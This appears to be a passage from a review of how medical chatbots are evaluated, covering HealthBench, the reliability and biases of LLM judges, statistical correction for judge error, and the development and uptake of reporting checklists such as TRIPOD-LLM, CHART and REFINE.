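OpenAI checked the judge by comparing its verdicts with physicians' on 34 criteria that many conversations share. It measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies criteria that are met and criteria that are not. This is a sensible choice because a judge that always answered "met" would agree with physicians 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.44.

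GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Borgohain and Mariathas report that its agreement with physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same range as agreement between physicians. This suggests that GPT-4.1 is about as good a judge as another physician, but also that two physicians would often reach different verdicts.

The check also left out the criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to grade Google's AI Overviews, and 35,028 of its 41,180 criteria (85%) were of this kind. These criteria may be easier to judge, since many name a specific fact, but a check on only the shared criteria can't show whether they are.

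### Later versions and critics

In 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases based on clinicians' conversations with a chatbot. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* describes its release alongside ChatGPT for Clinicians. That product scored 59.0%, compared with 48.1% for GPT-5.4 and 43.7% for answers written by physicians. Readers should know that OpenAI made the test, the judge and the highest-scoring product, though this doesn't show that the result is wrong.

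Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, tested their own company's system on the same 525 cases. With GPT-5.4 as the judge it scored 62.7%, which they present as a lead of 3.7 points over ChatGPT for Clinicians. Two other choices made a bigger difference than that:

- **The judge.** An earlier version of the system scored 58.5% with GPT-5 as the judge and 66.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The system runs on Gemini models, so the second judge may have favoured its own family, or it may simply be more lenient with everyone.
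- **The conversation.** In 115 cases the user sends a follow-up message, but the standard software passed on only the last message. Passing on the whole conversation raised the score by five or six points, without any change to the system.

*GAPS* (2025), which introduces a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for its weights and doesn't link its criteria to the strength of the medical evidence. This criticism is fair for criteria about treatment but less convincing for those about tone or clarity, which clinical guidelines seldom cover.

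The most serious criticism comes from *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026). They took an LLM's answers to 500 HealthBench questions, used another model to insert one error at a time, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, and scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

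The most common result was a tie. Counting each tie as half a win, the original answer won 59.9% of pairs under the rubric, where chance would give 50%. On HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question instead of 11, rubric scoring did barely better than chance. The original won most of the time for only three of the 13 error types. Wrong doses were among the errors rubrics missed most often, although the clinicians agreed that they mattered.

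Ties were also the most common result with two other judges, so a better judge wouldn't solve the problem. Most of the rubrics didn't mention the changed fact. The inserted errors may differ from the ones models make, and the original answers may have contained errors too. Even so, a high rubric score can't show that a response is free of dangerous mistakes.

Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each claim in an answer against web searches. In 380 pairs with equal rubric scores, this check caught about 78% of the inserted errors. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those claims were wrong. For now, such a check is more useful for choosing which answers a clinician should read than for producing a score.

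### How often judges agree with clinicians

Agreement depends heavily on what the judge is scoring. The table shows results from three studies: *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, on answers to patients' eye questions; *SycoEval-EM* (2026), on whether models gave in to simulated emergency patients; and the study of cancer conversations. The first two report Cohen's kappa, and the third the percentage of matching scores.

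| What the judge scored | Responses or conversations | Judge and clinician | Two clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye answers: accuracy | 640 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Eye answers: empathy | 640 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Eye answers: completeness | 640 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Emergency care: giving in to the patient | 95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Cancer: accuracy of evidence | 88 | 65% | 60% |

(Where a study compared the judge with two people separately, the table gives the first comparison. The raters in the cancer study were "medically trained annotators".)

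The judge for the eye answers did well on accuracy and empathy but noticeably worse on completeness, a difference that a single average would have hidden. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, concludes that they match clinicians better on concrete qualities than on empathy or harm. The empathy result here doesn't fit that pattern, which is a good reason to validate each axis instead of relying on a general rule.

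LLM judges can also miss an entire category of response even when agreement is high. In the emergency care study, one clinician labelled five of the 95 conversations as "avoidance" and another labelled ten, meaning that the model neither gave in nor properly refused. The panel of three LLM judges never used that label and used "appropriate rejection" more often than either clinician, so it probably counted some evasive responses as appropriate rejections.

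The way a team calculates agreement can also make a judge look better. The cancer study's main measure counted a success whenever the judge matched at least one of the two annotators, which gave 80.7% agreement on accuracy of evidence. But the annotators disagreed on 40% of conversations, and in those cases the judge could match either of two different ratings. The judge rated 61 of the 88 conversations "Strong", while the annotators gave that rating to 42 after settling their disagreements.

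*PatientAgentBench* (2026) reports that its LLM jury came within one point of clinicians on 79% to 93% of scores, with the lowest agreement on clinical safety. Agreement within one point is easy to reach on a short scale. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* found much stronger agreement on patients' questions about surgery, where the judge and physicians chose the same category out of four 93.1% of the time (kappa 0.85). Clear categories probably make agreement easier. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, found that physicians often disagreed about plausible answers that left emergency thresholds or follow-up plans implicit. A rubric could prevent some of these disagreements by stating whether implied advice counts.

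LLM judges can be more lenient or stricter than clinicians. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the stricter of two independent clinicians found that 52% of 50 responses handled uncertainty appropriately, while all four LLM judges gave figures 14 to 32 percentage points higher. The jury in *PatientAgentBench* tended to be stricter than clinicians. Adding judges doesn't necessarily help, because they can make the same mistake.

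### Length, order and model family

Judges often reward longer answers, partly because a longer answer has more chances to meet a rubric's positive criteria. HealthBench Professional therefore came with a length adjustment, which *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives as

adjusted score = *s* − *c*(*ℓ* − 2,000),

where *s* is the original score, *ℓ* is the answer's length in characters and *c* sets the size of the penalty. On HealthBench Professional, every 1,000 characters above 2,000 cost about 2.9 percentage points. On HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult conversations, they cost 7.8.

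This adjustment can change which model scores higher. On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6-sol's about 1,700. After the adjustment, KMed-31B scored 25% and GPT-5.6-sol scored 41%. The answer lengths imply original scores of about 42% and 39%, respectively. Some of the extra text may have been useful, so neither pair of scores is obviously the right one, and authors should report both.

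The order of two responses can also affect which one a judge prefers. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models as judges of German hospital texts that experts had also rated. In one test, the judges chose between two discharge summaries, one written by a person and one by a model. Swapping the order changed between 17% and 34% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. Teams can run every comparison in both orders and report how often the verdict changes.

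When swapping the order of the summaries changed the verdict, all six judges moved towards the model's summary more often than towards the human one. MedGemma was the most extreme, switching to the model's summary in 32% of pairs and to the human one in 2%.

It is hard to tell whether a judge prefers text from its own model family or LLM text in general. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama judges all favoured replies from a GPT-4-based tool over replies drafted by clinicians, so self-preference alone may not explain GPT-4's scores. McKinney and colleagues recommend a judge from a different family than the tested models. This is good advice for comparing models, but it may not make comparisons between models and clinicians fair.

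Pakull and colleagues also had model judges look for errors in letters to cancer patients. The judges found between 13% and 90% of the harmful errors. The judge that found 90% agreed least with the experts overall, probably because it raised many false alarms. Using judges instead of experts changed the winner in 41.7% of the comparisons between summaries. Stronger closed models might do better, but the hospital's privacy rules limit their use, so these open models are a realistic choice there.

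### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Two error rates show how far to trust a judge that flags unsafe responses. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe responses that it flags, and specificity is the share of safe responses that it correctly leaves alone. If *θ* is the true share of unsafe responses, the share that the judge flags is

*p* = sensitivity × *θ* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *θ*).

The first part is correct flags and the second is false alarms. Solving for *θ* gives

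*θ* = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists have used this correction for imperfect screening tests since 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.70 flags 12% of responses. If its specificity is 0.95, the corrected rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1), or about 11%. With a specificity of 0.90, it would be about 3%. The table shows why, using 1,000 responses of which the judge flags 120.

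| | Specificity 0.95 | Specificity 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses | 108 | 33 |
| Unsafe responses that the judge flags | 75 | 23 |
| Safe responses that the judge flags | 45 | 97 |
| Unsafe responses that the judge misses | 32 | 10 |

Most responses are safe, so a small drop in specificity produces many false alarms. If a paper reports only "12% unsafe", readers can't tell which column that figure describes.

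The error rates are themselves estimates. If clinicians check 100 safe responses and the judge classifies 95 of them correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity runs from about 89% to 98%. The corrected rate could be anywhere from about 1% to almost 15%, even if the sensitivity were known exactly. Lee and colleagues provide an interval that allows for uncertainty in both error rates and in the test itself.

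A team that needs clinicians' labels to check the judge could instead report those labels alone. By Lee and colleagues' formula, if 10% of responses are unsafe, the judge's sensitivity and specificity must both reach about 93% before the corrected result is more precise than the clinicians' labels alone, however many responses the judge scores. None of the seven judges they tested met the equivalent threshold on Chatbot Arena, a general set of human preferences, though one did on an easier benchmark.

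The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates in the validation sample and in the main test. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) provides figures that show how this assumption can fail. Four models answered clinical questions with a standard prompt and with a prompt that told them to identify missing evidence and avoid firm conclusions without it. The judge, GPT-5.4-nano, rated 49.3% of answers to the standard prompt unsafe, compared with 24.7% of answers to the second prompt. A blinded review by three clinicians put the judge's sensitivity at 1.00 and its specificity at 0.55.

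Applying those error rates to both prompts gives corrected figures of about 8% and −37%, and the second is impossible. A judge with a specificity of 0.55 should flag at least 45% of any set of answers, even if all of them are safe. Its specificity must therefore have been much higher for the cautious answers than in the review. The new prompt also helped when Claude Sonnet 5 was the judge, but the reduction was 13.1 points instead of 24.7. Afrasyab sensibly concludes that such results show the direction of an effect but not its true size.

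Comparisons between models have the same weakness. Suppose 5% of each model's responses are unsafe and the judge's sensitivity is 0.70 for both, but its specificity is 0.95 for Model A and 0.90 for Model B, perhaps because B writes longer answers. The judge flags 8% of A's responses and 13% of B's. If the team corrects both figures with A's error rates, the estimated unsafe rates are 5% for A and 12% for B, although the models are equally safe. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which shared error rates made the more accurate of two models look clearly worse. Teams should therefore validate the judge on responses from every model they compare.

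### What a checklist should require

A checklist should require six things from any team that uses an LLM judge. The table shows how fully two existing checklists cover them. MEDAI-LLM-SUMM is for studies of medical summaries, and TRIPOD-LLM is more general.

| What authors should report | MEDAI-LLM-SUMM | TRIPOD-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's name and exact version | Requires (B4) | Only the "characteristics" of models that label data (8c) |
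| The full judging prompt | Requires (B4, B5) | No explicit requirement |
| The rubric, including weights and the rule for combining points | Requires the criteria and scale instructions (B5) | Requires labelling guidelines (8a) |
| The human validation sample: its size, how the team chose it and who rated it | Requires validation against people, but not these details (B4) | Requires the correlation with human ratings, where applicable (7b) |
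| Sensitivity and specificity for each axis and tested model | Requires agreement and patterns of error (D5) | No requirement |
| Any link between the judge and a tested model | No requirement | No requirement |

Gallifant and colleagues wrote the TRIPOD-LLM items on labelling mainly with human annotators in mind, so authors could easily overlook them when using a language model as a judge. The requirements from Khoruzhaya and colleagues are much clearer, and D5 also covers whether the judge gives the same verdict on repeated runs. But they allow agreement statistics in place of error rates. Readers can't correct a result with kappa alone, because it doesn't show how many of the disagreements were false positives.

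As with two human raters, the simplest solution is to publish the four counts of agreement and disagreement between the judge and the clinicians for each axis and tested model. For scores with more than two levels, a larger table can report the counts.

The last item should cover whether the judge and the evaluated model share a developer or model family, and whether the judge helped write the questions, reference answers or rubric. It should also cover training, because some developers now use rubric scores to train their models. A model trained on the same kind of rubric, with the same judge, may learn what that judge rewards without giving better medical advice.

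## How experts agree on a checklist and what stands in the way

A list of what to report about LLM judges is only a suggestion until enough people in the field accept it. Developers of reporting guidelines usually seek that acceptance through a Delphi process, in which a panel of experts votes anonymously in several rounds and gets feedback between them. Panelists can change their minds after reading each other's reasons, and anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague.

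### From literature review to published checklist

*Guidance for Developers of Health Research Reporting Guidelines* (Moher, Schulz and colleagues, 2010) sets out the usual process in 18 steps. Developers first check whether they could use or extend an existing guideline. If not, they review the literature to see what papers leave out and which omissions could hide bias. They turn the results into candidate items for a Delphi panel to rate. For a checklist on abstracts of randomised trials, for example, the developers invited 109 people to rate 27 items over three rounds.

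A smaller group, ideally at most about 30 people, then meets for one to three days to decide which items to keep. Afterwards, a few members write the checklist, pilot-test it with users and prepare a paper explaining each item. Moher and colleagues put the cost at about 120,000 Canadian dollars in 2010, mostly for the meeting. They treat the meeting and the writing as essential, but the Delphi vote and the pilot test as optional.

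The developers of TRIPOD-LLM, CHART and REFINE all saved money by working online, but otherwise they followed this path to very different degrees.

| | TRIPOD-LLM | CHART | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate items | 64 | 140 | 39, plus nine that panellists proposed |
| People who voted | 26 of 56 invited | 531 of 1,043 invited | 54 of 55 invited |
| Rounds of voting | One | Two | Two |
| Threshold | Extra discussion if under 50% chose "essential" | 80% for "include" or "maybe include" | 75% for "keep as is" or "keep with modification" |
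| Meeting | Two online sessions | Three online sessions, 12 hours in total, with a 48-member panel | None; six people settled the wording in a shared document |
| Pilot test | None reported | Two rounds with authors of earlier chatbot studies | None with outside users |
| Timetable | Survey in March 2024, publication in January 2025 | Literature search in October 2023, publication in August 2025 | Protocol in August 2025, publication in February 2026 |

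TRIPOD-LLM's "expedited Delphi" was really a survey followed by a discussion, because nobody voted again after seeing the results. The first discussion session took place the day before the survey closed. Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge that working so fast may have limited the consensus and the range of opinions. They published transcripts of the discussion, so readers can check how the group settled each item.

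CHART had the most thorough process. According to *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, the voters could read one another's comments before the second round. In each round of the pilot, five authors applied the draft to ten published studies. They asked for small changes to the wording and order but didn't call any item inappropriate.

REFINE had by far the highest turnout, perhaps because its invitations explained how panellists could become co-authors. Half of the experts invited for the other two guidelines didn't vote, and those who did may have been unusually keen on checklists, a problem that high turnout prevents.

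The thresholds in the table aren't directly comparable because the guidelines count support differently. Suppose 40% of voters consider an item essential, 45% consider it desirable and 15% would leave it out. Under TRIPOD-LLM's rule, the item needs more discussion because fewer than half of the voters called it essential. If the same people voted "include", "maybe include" and "exclude" under CHART's rule, the item would pass the 80% threshold with 85% support, because "maybe include" counts as support.

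### What the votes settle

All 39 of REFINE's draft items reached the threshold in the first round. Mese and colleagues revised three of them because at least a third of each item's supporters wanted changes. In the second round, the panel approved all 13 revised or new items. CHART's panel cut much more of its list, but it discussed the disputed items until nobody objected, so it never needed a formal vote.

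Panellists can easily agree that authors should report something, because they don't have to change their own methods to do so. A researcher who always uses five-point scales and one who always uses yes-or-no judgements can both support an item that requires authors to describe their scale. Each extra item also seems like little work when people rate it separately, even if the whole checklist takes hours to complete.

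Choosing one scale for everyone would be much harder. If REFINE's 54 panellists had to pick a standard measure of harm, perhaps 24 would want a four-point scale, 18 a yes-or-no judgement and 12 a count of harmful errors. All 54 might agree that authors should report which measure they used, but the most popular measure would have only 44% support. Whichever measure was chosen, researchers in some fields would have to give up a method they know and could no longer compare new results with their earlier studies.

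More rounds of voting might settle on one measure without establishing which detects harm best. It would be better to test the rival measures on the same few hundred answers before the vote, and compare how long each takes, how well raters agree and which dangerous answers each one misses. Panellists could then change their minds because of the results, and not only because most of the panel disagreed with them.

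People can interpret a checklist item differently even after a unanimous vote for it. *AID-RT*, a 2026 proposal for documenting AI in radiotherapy, cites a test in which six researchers scored ten papers using TRIPOD and PROBAST, a risk-of-bias tool. Their agreement was no better than chance. Users of SQUIRE, a guideline for reports on improving healthcare, disagreed about what "theory" meant. Some took it to mean how an intervention was supposed to work, and others a management method such as Six Sigma.

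Pilot tests can catch such problems, but only if the developers look for them. CHART's developers asked testers which items were unclear, which is useful but may miss an item that two people confidently interpret in different ways. Developers could test for this better by having several people mark the same papers and publishing how often they agreed on each item. This would have taken fairly little extra work for CHART, whose testers were already applying the draft to published studies.

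### Fast models and slow panels

Nearly every study that CHART's developers reviewed tested ChatGPT as it was in 2023. By the time they published the guideline in August 2025, many models could reason before answering, search the web and interpret images. The panel had widened the scope from LLMs to all generative AI, but the paper warns that the checklist may not fully suit models that work with more than text.

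Developers can shorten the wait by releasing a draft. TRIPOD-LLM's developers posted a preprint, *The TRIPOD-LLM Statement*, in July 2024, less than five months after their survey opened. It had the same number of items as the journal version, so authors could start using the checklist almost six months before the journal version came out. Developers can also write items that stay useful over time, such as REFINE's item on reporting all generation settings.

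All three groups also plan to keep revising their guidelines. The TRIPOD-LLM and CHART groups call theirs living guidelines, an idea borrowed from clinical practice guidelines. Developers of a living guideline monitor new research and revise individual recommendations when necessary, instead of rewriting the whole document every few years.

TRIPOD-LLM has the most ambitious plan for updates. Its panel is supposed to meet every three months to consider new research and public comments, and can then change, merge, split or retire items. CHART's core group is supposed to meet every six months for the first two years. Any change to CHART needs the support of 90% of a 14-member panel. This threshold is higher than the one for the original items, to prevent hasty revisions. REFINE promises a formal review only every two years.

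| Guideline | Planned review | Revised versions listed by EQUATOR |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM | Every three months from January 2025 | None by July 2026 |
| CHART | Every six months from August 2025 | None by May 2026 |

By July 2026, TRIPOD-LLM's panel should have met about six times. Gallifant and colleagues had promised to announce new versions of the guideline on EQUATOR's website, but its entry in EQUATOR's library had not changed since 10 January 2025. The panel may have met and decided that nothing needed changing, or made small edits only on the guideline's own site. Some changes are clearly needed, however, because the form that came with a 2026 radiology paper, *The TRIPOD-LLM Statement*, still includes the ill-fitting title item about "the outcome to be predicted".

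CHART has had less time for a revision, and EQUATOR's entry last showed none when *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* was less than a year old. REFINE's first review isn't due until 2028. MI-CLEAR-LLM is the only one of these LLM checklists with a published update, which a group of seven people produced about 14 months after the first version. One case doesn't prove much, but seven people can probably agree on a revision more easily than a large international panel can.

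Frequent updates also have drawbacks. Moher and colleagues think small annual revisions could be counterproductive and prefer occasional major ones with clear version numbers. If a checklist changed four times a year, two papers published in the same month could follow different versions, and journals would have to keep correcting their instructions. TRIPOD-LLM asks authors to cite the version they used, which helps readers, but papers could still follow different versions.

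Funding is another difficulty. *The Living Guidelines Handbook*, a manual for clinical guidelines, lists funding, governance, skills and time as conditions for a living guideline to be feasible. Moher and colleagues knew of no funder with a specific remit to support work on reporting guidelines, and REFINE had no dedicated funding. REFINE's developers promise a review every two years, which is less ambitious than the TRIPOD-LLM plan but more likely to happen.

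A good compromise would be to change the required items only every two years or so and update the examples whenever necessary. For instance, the item on settings could stay the same while a web page listed the settings available in current models. Authors would get up-to-date advice without having to work out which checklist applied to them.

### Too many checklists

Luo, Wang and colleagues, in *Lack of methodological rigor and limited coverage of generative artificial intelligence*, found 68 reporting guidelines for medical AI published by the end of 2024, before CHART or REFINE existed. They report significant overlap among the guidelines, especially in medical imaging, which was the subject of a fifth of them. Only a third of the 68 followed EQUATOR's recommendations for developing a guideline, and only 40% described their development process.

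Complaints about the number of reporting guidelines predate LLMs. *Developing standards for reporting implementation studies of complex interventions (StaRI)* describes a 2015 Delphi process in which panellists warned of "publication guideline fatigue" and were divided over whether the new checklist should refer authors to existing ones or incorporate them. *Should editors be more involved in the development of reporting guidelines?* (2018) advised journal editors to be wary of publishing guidelines that add nothing worthwhile to existing ones.

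Loder (2015), in *Elizabeth Loder on the proliferation of medical research reporting guidelines*, worried that reporting guidelines could burden authors and encourage complacency. Some authors had refused to add details she asked for because the trial guideline CONSORT didn't require them. She still thought the guidelines' benefits far outweighed their drawbacks, and she later helped to develop CHART.

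Howick, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *Do overly complex reporting guidelines remove the focus from good clinical trials?*, were much more critical. CONSORT alone had more than 25 versions for particular kinds of trial. They argued that researchers have an incentive to keep writing guidelines because successful ones attract many citations, and that following guidelines takes time away from designing good studies. They gave the example of a well-reported trial that compared a schizophrenia drug with a placebo, even though reviews had already shown that such drugs prevent relapses.

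The example shows that a checklist can't fix a poorly chosen comparison, but not that the checklist caused the poor choice. David Moher, who helped develop CONSORT and PRISMA, replied in the same debate that simpler guidelines wouldn't necessarily attract more users or improve reporting. He thought the bigger problem was that researchers get no reward for following guidelines. Both sides could be right, since researchers who gain little from completing one checklist have even less reason to complete three.

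*What influences whether researchers adhere to healthcare reporting guidelines successfully?* (Harwood, Albury and colleagues, 2026) combined 18 studies of researchers' experiences. Some researchers complained that there were now too many guideline extensions, and some filled in checklists without reading the full guidance. The searches date from 2021, so the findings don't cover LLM checklists specifically. But almost all of the team work with EQUATOR, which promotes reporting guidelines, so they had little reason to exaggerate complaints about them.

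Developers can avoid some duplication by following Harwood's suggestion, in *Ideas generated from workshops and focus groups*, to check EQUATOR's register of guidelines under development and contact the developers of related ones. This is sensible but not sufficient. The developers of TRIPOD-LLM knew about CHART, and the two groups shared some members, but their checklists still overlap.

Merging checklists would help more. In 2021 Moher wrote that the groups behind CONSORT and SPIRIT, its counterpart for trial protocols, were working together to bring key extensions into a single checklist. One of Harwood's co-authors is leading similar work on guidelines for nutrition studies. The LLM groups have instead recommended using their checklists alongside others.

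Merging the checklists would probably require outside pressure, because each group would have to give up its own title and some future citations. Journals could provide that pressure by jointly adopting one core list for all LLM studies. They could start without waiting for a new Delphi process, since the existing panels have already approved most of the items the list would need.

### Who sits on the panel

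Fourteen of the 23 TRIPOD-LLM voters who gave their location were from North America, and about three-quarters of all the voters worked mainly in AI or informatics. In REFINE's development group, 68% had expertise in radiology AI and 51% were from Germany or the United States. CHART's 48-member panel was more varied, with statisticians, ethicists, journal editors and regulatory experts as well as clinicians, but only four members were patient representatives.

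A dominant group can have a lot of power even under a high threshold. If REFINE's voters had the same mix as the whole development group, the 68% from radiology AI could reach 75% with support from only about a fifth of the other voters. Nothing suggests that they voted as a bloc, and they didn't need to because every item passed, but they could have done so if the panel had been choosing a scoring rule.

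REFINE's general items apply in any specialty, but a narrow panel can fail to think of others. A psychiatrist might want to know how a chatbot's answers change over weeks of conversation, and a doctor in rural Kenya might want to know whether the model works with a poor internet connection. Inviting more people helps only if they have different experiences. CHART's developers found some of their 1,043 invitees through papers in leading journals and panel members' own contacts, which tends to favour people who are well connected.

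Published ratings of guidelines aren't much help in judging panels either. Vinay, Jodalli and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, gave TRIPOD-LLM 100% for stakeholder involvement and CHART 97%, although CHART had 20 times as many voters. They used AGREE II, a tool for appraising clinical practice guidelines, which can produce odd results for reporting guidelines. For example, they criticised TRIPOD+AI for not clearly presenting the options for managing a health condition, which a reporting guideline isn't meant to do. Their simpler observations are more useful, such as that everyone who wrote the first MI-CLEAR-LLM came from one field and that several checklists had no procedure for updates.

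Developers could publish votes by profession and region. They would then need to reconsider an item with 80% support overall but only 30% among nurses. For contested choices, such as a standard harm scale, they could require majority support within each major group as well as overall. This would slow agreement, but a scale that most nurses reject is unlikely to work in studies where nurses are the raters.

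### Medicine and computer science

Panels also have to bring together two fields that use some of the same terms differently. In machine learning, a "validation set" usually means data that researchers use to adjust a model before the final test, while in medicine "validation" often means the test itself, preferably on patients from another hospital. A clinician who reads "90% accuracy on validation" in a machine learning paper could therefore trust the model far too much.

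The guidelines themselves use terms inconsistently. TRIPOD-LLM's glossary uses "data leakage" for what REFINE calls "contamination". CHART counts a model as "tuned" if it retrieves documents before answering, although many computer scientists would not call this tuning. CHART's developers noticed the general problem and, after the first meeting, set up a group of generative AI experts to revise the terms and items. The full panel then reviewed the changes. REFINE's developers also standardised their terms, but only after voting had finished, so most panellists had rated the items before the definitions were final.

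A shared glossary would be one of the easiest things for the groups to agree on, because nobody would have to change how they do research. It could list both fields' words for the same idea and warn about words with two meanings. Authors could also avoid confusion over terms by describing what they did, for example "we used these 200 cases to choose the prompt and those 500 to test it".

Publishing habits are harder to change. Medical journals can refuse a paper that comes without a completed checklist, but many LLM researchers publish first as preprints or at computer science conferences, where those rules don't apply. Gallifant and colleagues note that researchers keep up with the field by posting preprints quickly and reporting them however they choose. Authors who first see a checklist when they submit to a journal may also see it too late, because they can't recover a query date or prompt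 they didn't save. Preprint servers and conferences could ask for a few core items, such as the model version, query dates and full prompts, with little extra work for authors.

### Commercial interests

Many of the people who know most about medical AI have financial ties to companies that sell it. One REFINE contributor receives research support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, among others, and co-founded an imaging company. Others consult for medical technology firms or own shares in them. Industry has also funded developers of earlier reporting guidelines. In a survey that Moher and colleagues cite, 17% of the developers who responded had received funds from the pharmaceutical industry.

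Excluding everyone with such ties would deprive the panels of expertise, and there is no sign that the ties weakened REFINE. Its panel approved items on contamination and harmful outputs that some companies might prefer to avoid. A checklist that lets authors write "not disclosed" about a closed model also poses little risk to a company.

Disclosing interests at the end of the paper, as REFINE's contributors did, wouldn't be enough for a vote on a standard scoring rule, because the choice of rule can decide which product ranks first. A company whose model writes long answers would benefit from a rubric with many positive points, and a company that owns a popular benchmark would benefit if its scoring became the standard. People with a stake in a tested product could still give evidence and comment on drafts, but they should leave the final choice to others.

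Journals have a stake in guidelines too, since guideline papers attract citations. Two of the three members of REFINE's steering committee were section editors at the journal that published it. They disclosed this and took no part in the peer review, which is the right way to handle such a conflict. CHART's developers published their guideline in six journals at once, which made it less dependent on any one of them.

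## Whether checklists change what gets reported

Authors may not use a checklist even if six journals publish it together. Researchers usually check whether authors use a guideline by measuring adherence, the share of its items that a published report satisfies. High adherence doesn't prove that the guideline changed what authors reported, because they might have included the same details without it.

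### Radiology studies before and after TRIPOD-LLM

Suh and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on LLM studies. They checked 246 radiology studies published between ChatGPT's release and the end of 2024 for details that TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLEAR-LLM cover. They compared the studies published before 25 July 2024, when the TRIPOD-LLM preprint came out, with those published on or after that date.

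| Information reported | All 246 studies | Before (124 studies) | After (122 studies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | 27.6% | 26.6% | 28.7% |
| Date of access | 35.8% | 37.1% | 34.4% |
| Use of an API | 25.2% | 26.6% | 23.8% |
| Full prompts | 41.1% | 51.6% | 30.3% |
| Number of attempts | 22.8% | 27.4% | 18.0% |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | 16.7% | 13.7% | 19.7% |

(For sampling settings, the paper's text also gives an overall figure of 13.8%, but the counts in its table add up to 16.7%.)

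Version reporting hardly changed, but a smaller share of studies reported their full prompts. This fall was the only difference that remained significant after correction for 27 comparisons. The new checklist is unlikely to have caused it. About two-thirds of the fall came from studies that gave example prompts instead of the full set, which rose from 25.8% to 40.2% of all studies. Later studies may have used more or longer prompts, which are harder to publish in full, but this is a guess.

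This is a weak test of TRIPOD-LLM. The later period lasted just over five months, and papers often take longer than that to go from submission to publication. Many papers in the "after" group must have been finished before the preprint existed. MI-CLEAR-LLM came out later, in September 2024, and Gallifant and colleagues published the journal version of TRIPOD-LLM on 8 January 2025, after the last of the 246 studies. The comparison also doesn't separate authors who used a checklist from those who had never heard of one.

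The samples were small too. Version reporting rose by 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to +13, so a real improvement of ten points could easily have gone undetected. Suh and colleagues acknowledge the short period and the problem with publication dates. Reporting was still poor in December 2024, as they point out, but this doesn't show that authors had seen the checklists and ignored them. Their figures are more useful as a baseline for later audits.

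### Newer audits of LLM studies

In *Large language models for systematic reviews*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues report a larger audit of 229 studies in which LLMs help with systematic-review tasks such as screening articles or extracting data. The studies contained 440 separate tests. Lai and colleagues scored them from 0 to 1 on each item of an adapted version of CHART. The average was 0.52 overall, but only 0.30 for model details and 0.12 for protocol information.

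The most worrying gap is that in all but one of the 440 tests, the authors didn't report locking the test set before improving their prompt. Readers can't rule out that a team fitted its prompt to the test articles, which would make its score too high. In 47.5% of the tests, the authors still claimed that the LLM was ready for practical use, though they nearly always qualified the claim.

Lai and colleagues searched for studies up to 1 December 2025, less than four months after CHART came out, and CHART is for studies of health advice, not article screening, so this audit doesn't show that CHART failed. But many of these authors presumably knew PRISMA well, since they were working on systematic reviews. Knowing one reporting guideline apparently doesn't lead researchers to describe a new kind of study fully.

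A smaller audit has an even clearer timing problem. In *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, Unger, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used TRIPOD-LLM to assess 23 studies on kidney disease and found frequent gaps in how they reported data handling and prompts. The search for these studies took place on 21 July 2024, four days before the TRIPOD-LLM preprint appeared, so none of the studies could have followed the published guideline.

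A proper test of whether checklists change reporting would need studies that began after the checklists came out, and would have to record which authors used one. Even then, reporting could improve for other reasons. For example, Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that more abstracts specified the model in 2026 than in 2023, but that may be because authors had become more aware that models with similar names behave differently.

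### What happened with older guidelines

Older guidelines have had decades to take effect. *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to check 21,041 reports of randomised trials against CONSORT, first published in 1996. Reports from before 1990 covered 27% of the items on average, compared with 34% in the 1990s and 57% after 2010.

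This is a large improvement in the average, but individual items differed widely. Nearly all the reports (95.9%) explained the scientific background. Far fewer gave the details that readers need to judge a trial. Only 16.1% described how the researchers concealed the treatment allocation to stop staff from steering particular patients into one group, and 2.2% told readers how to find the protocol.

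The rise also doesn't show how much CONSORT improved reporting. Over the same decades, trial registration became common and online publishing gave authors more space for their methods. Reporting was already better in the 1990s than before, although CONSORT didn't exist for most of that decade. The sample included only open-access papers, and its mix of specialties and journals may have changed over time. Srinivasan and colleagues rightly claim only that much of the gain coincided with CONSORT's updates.

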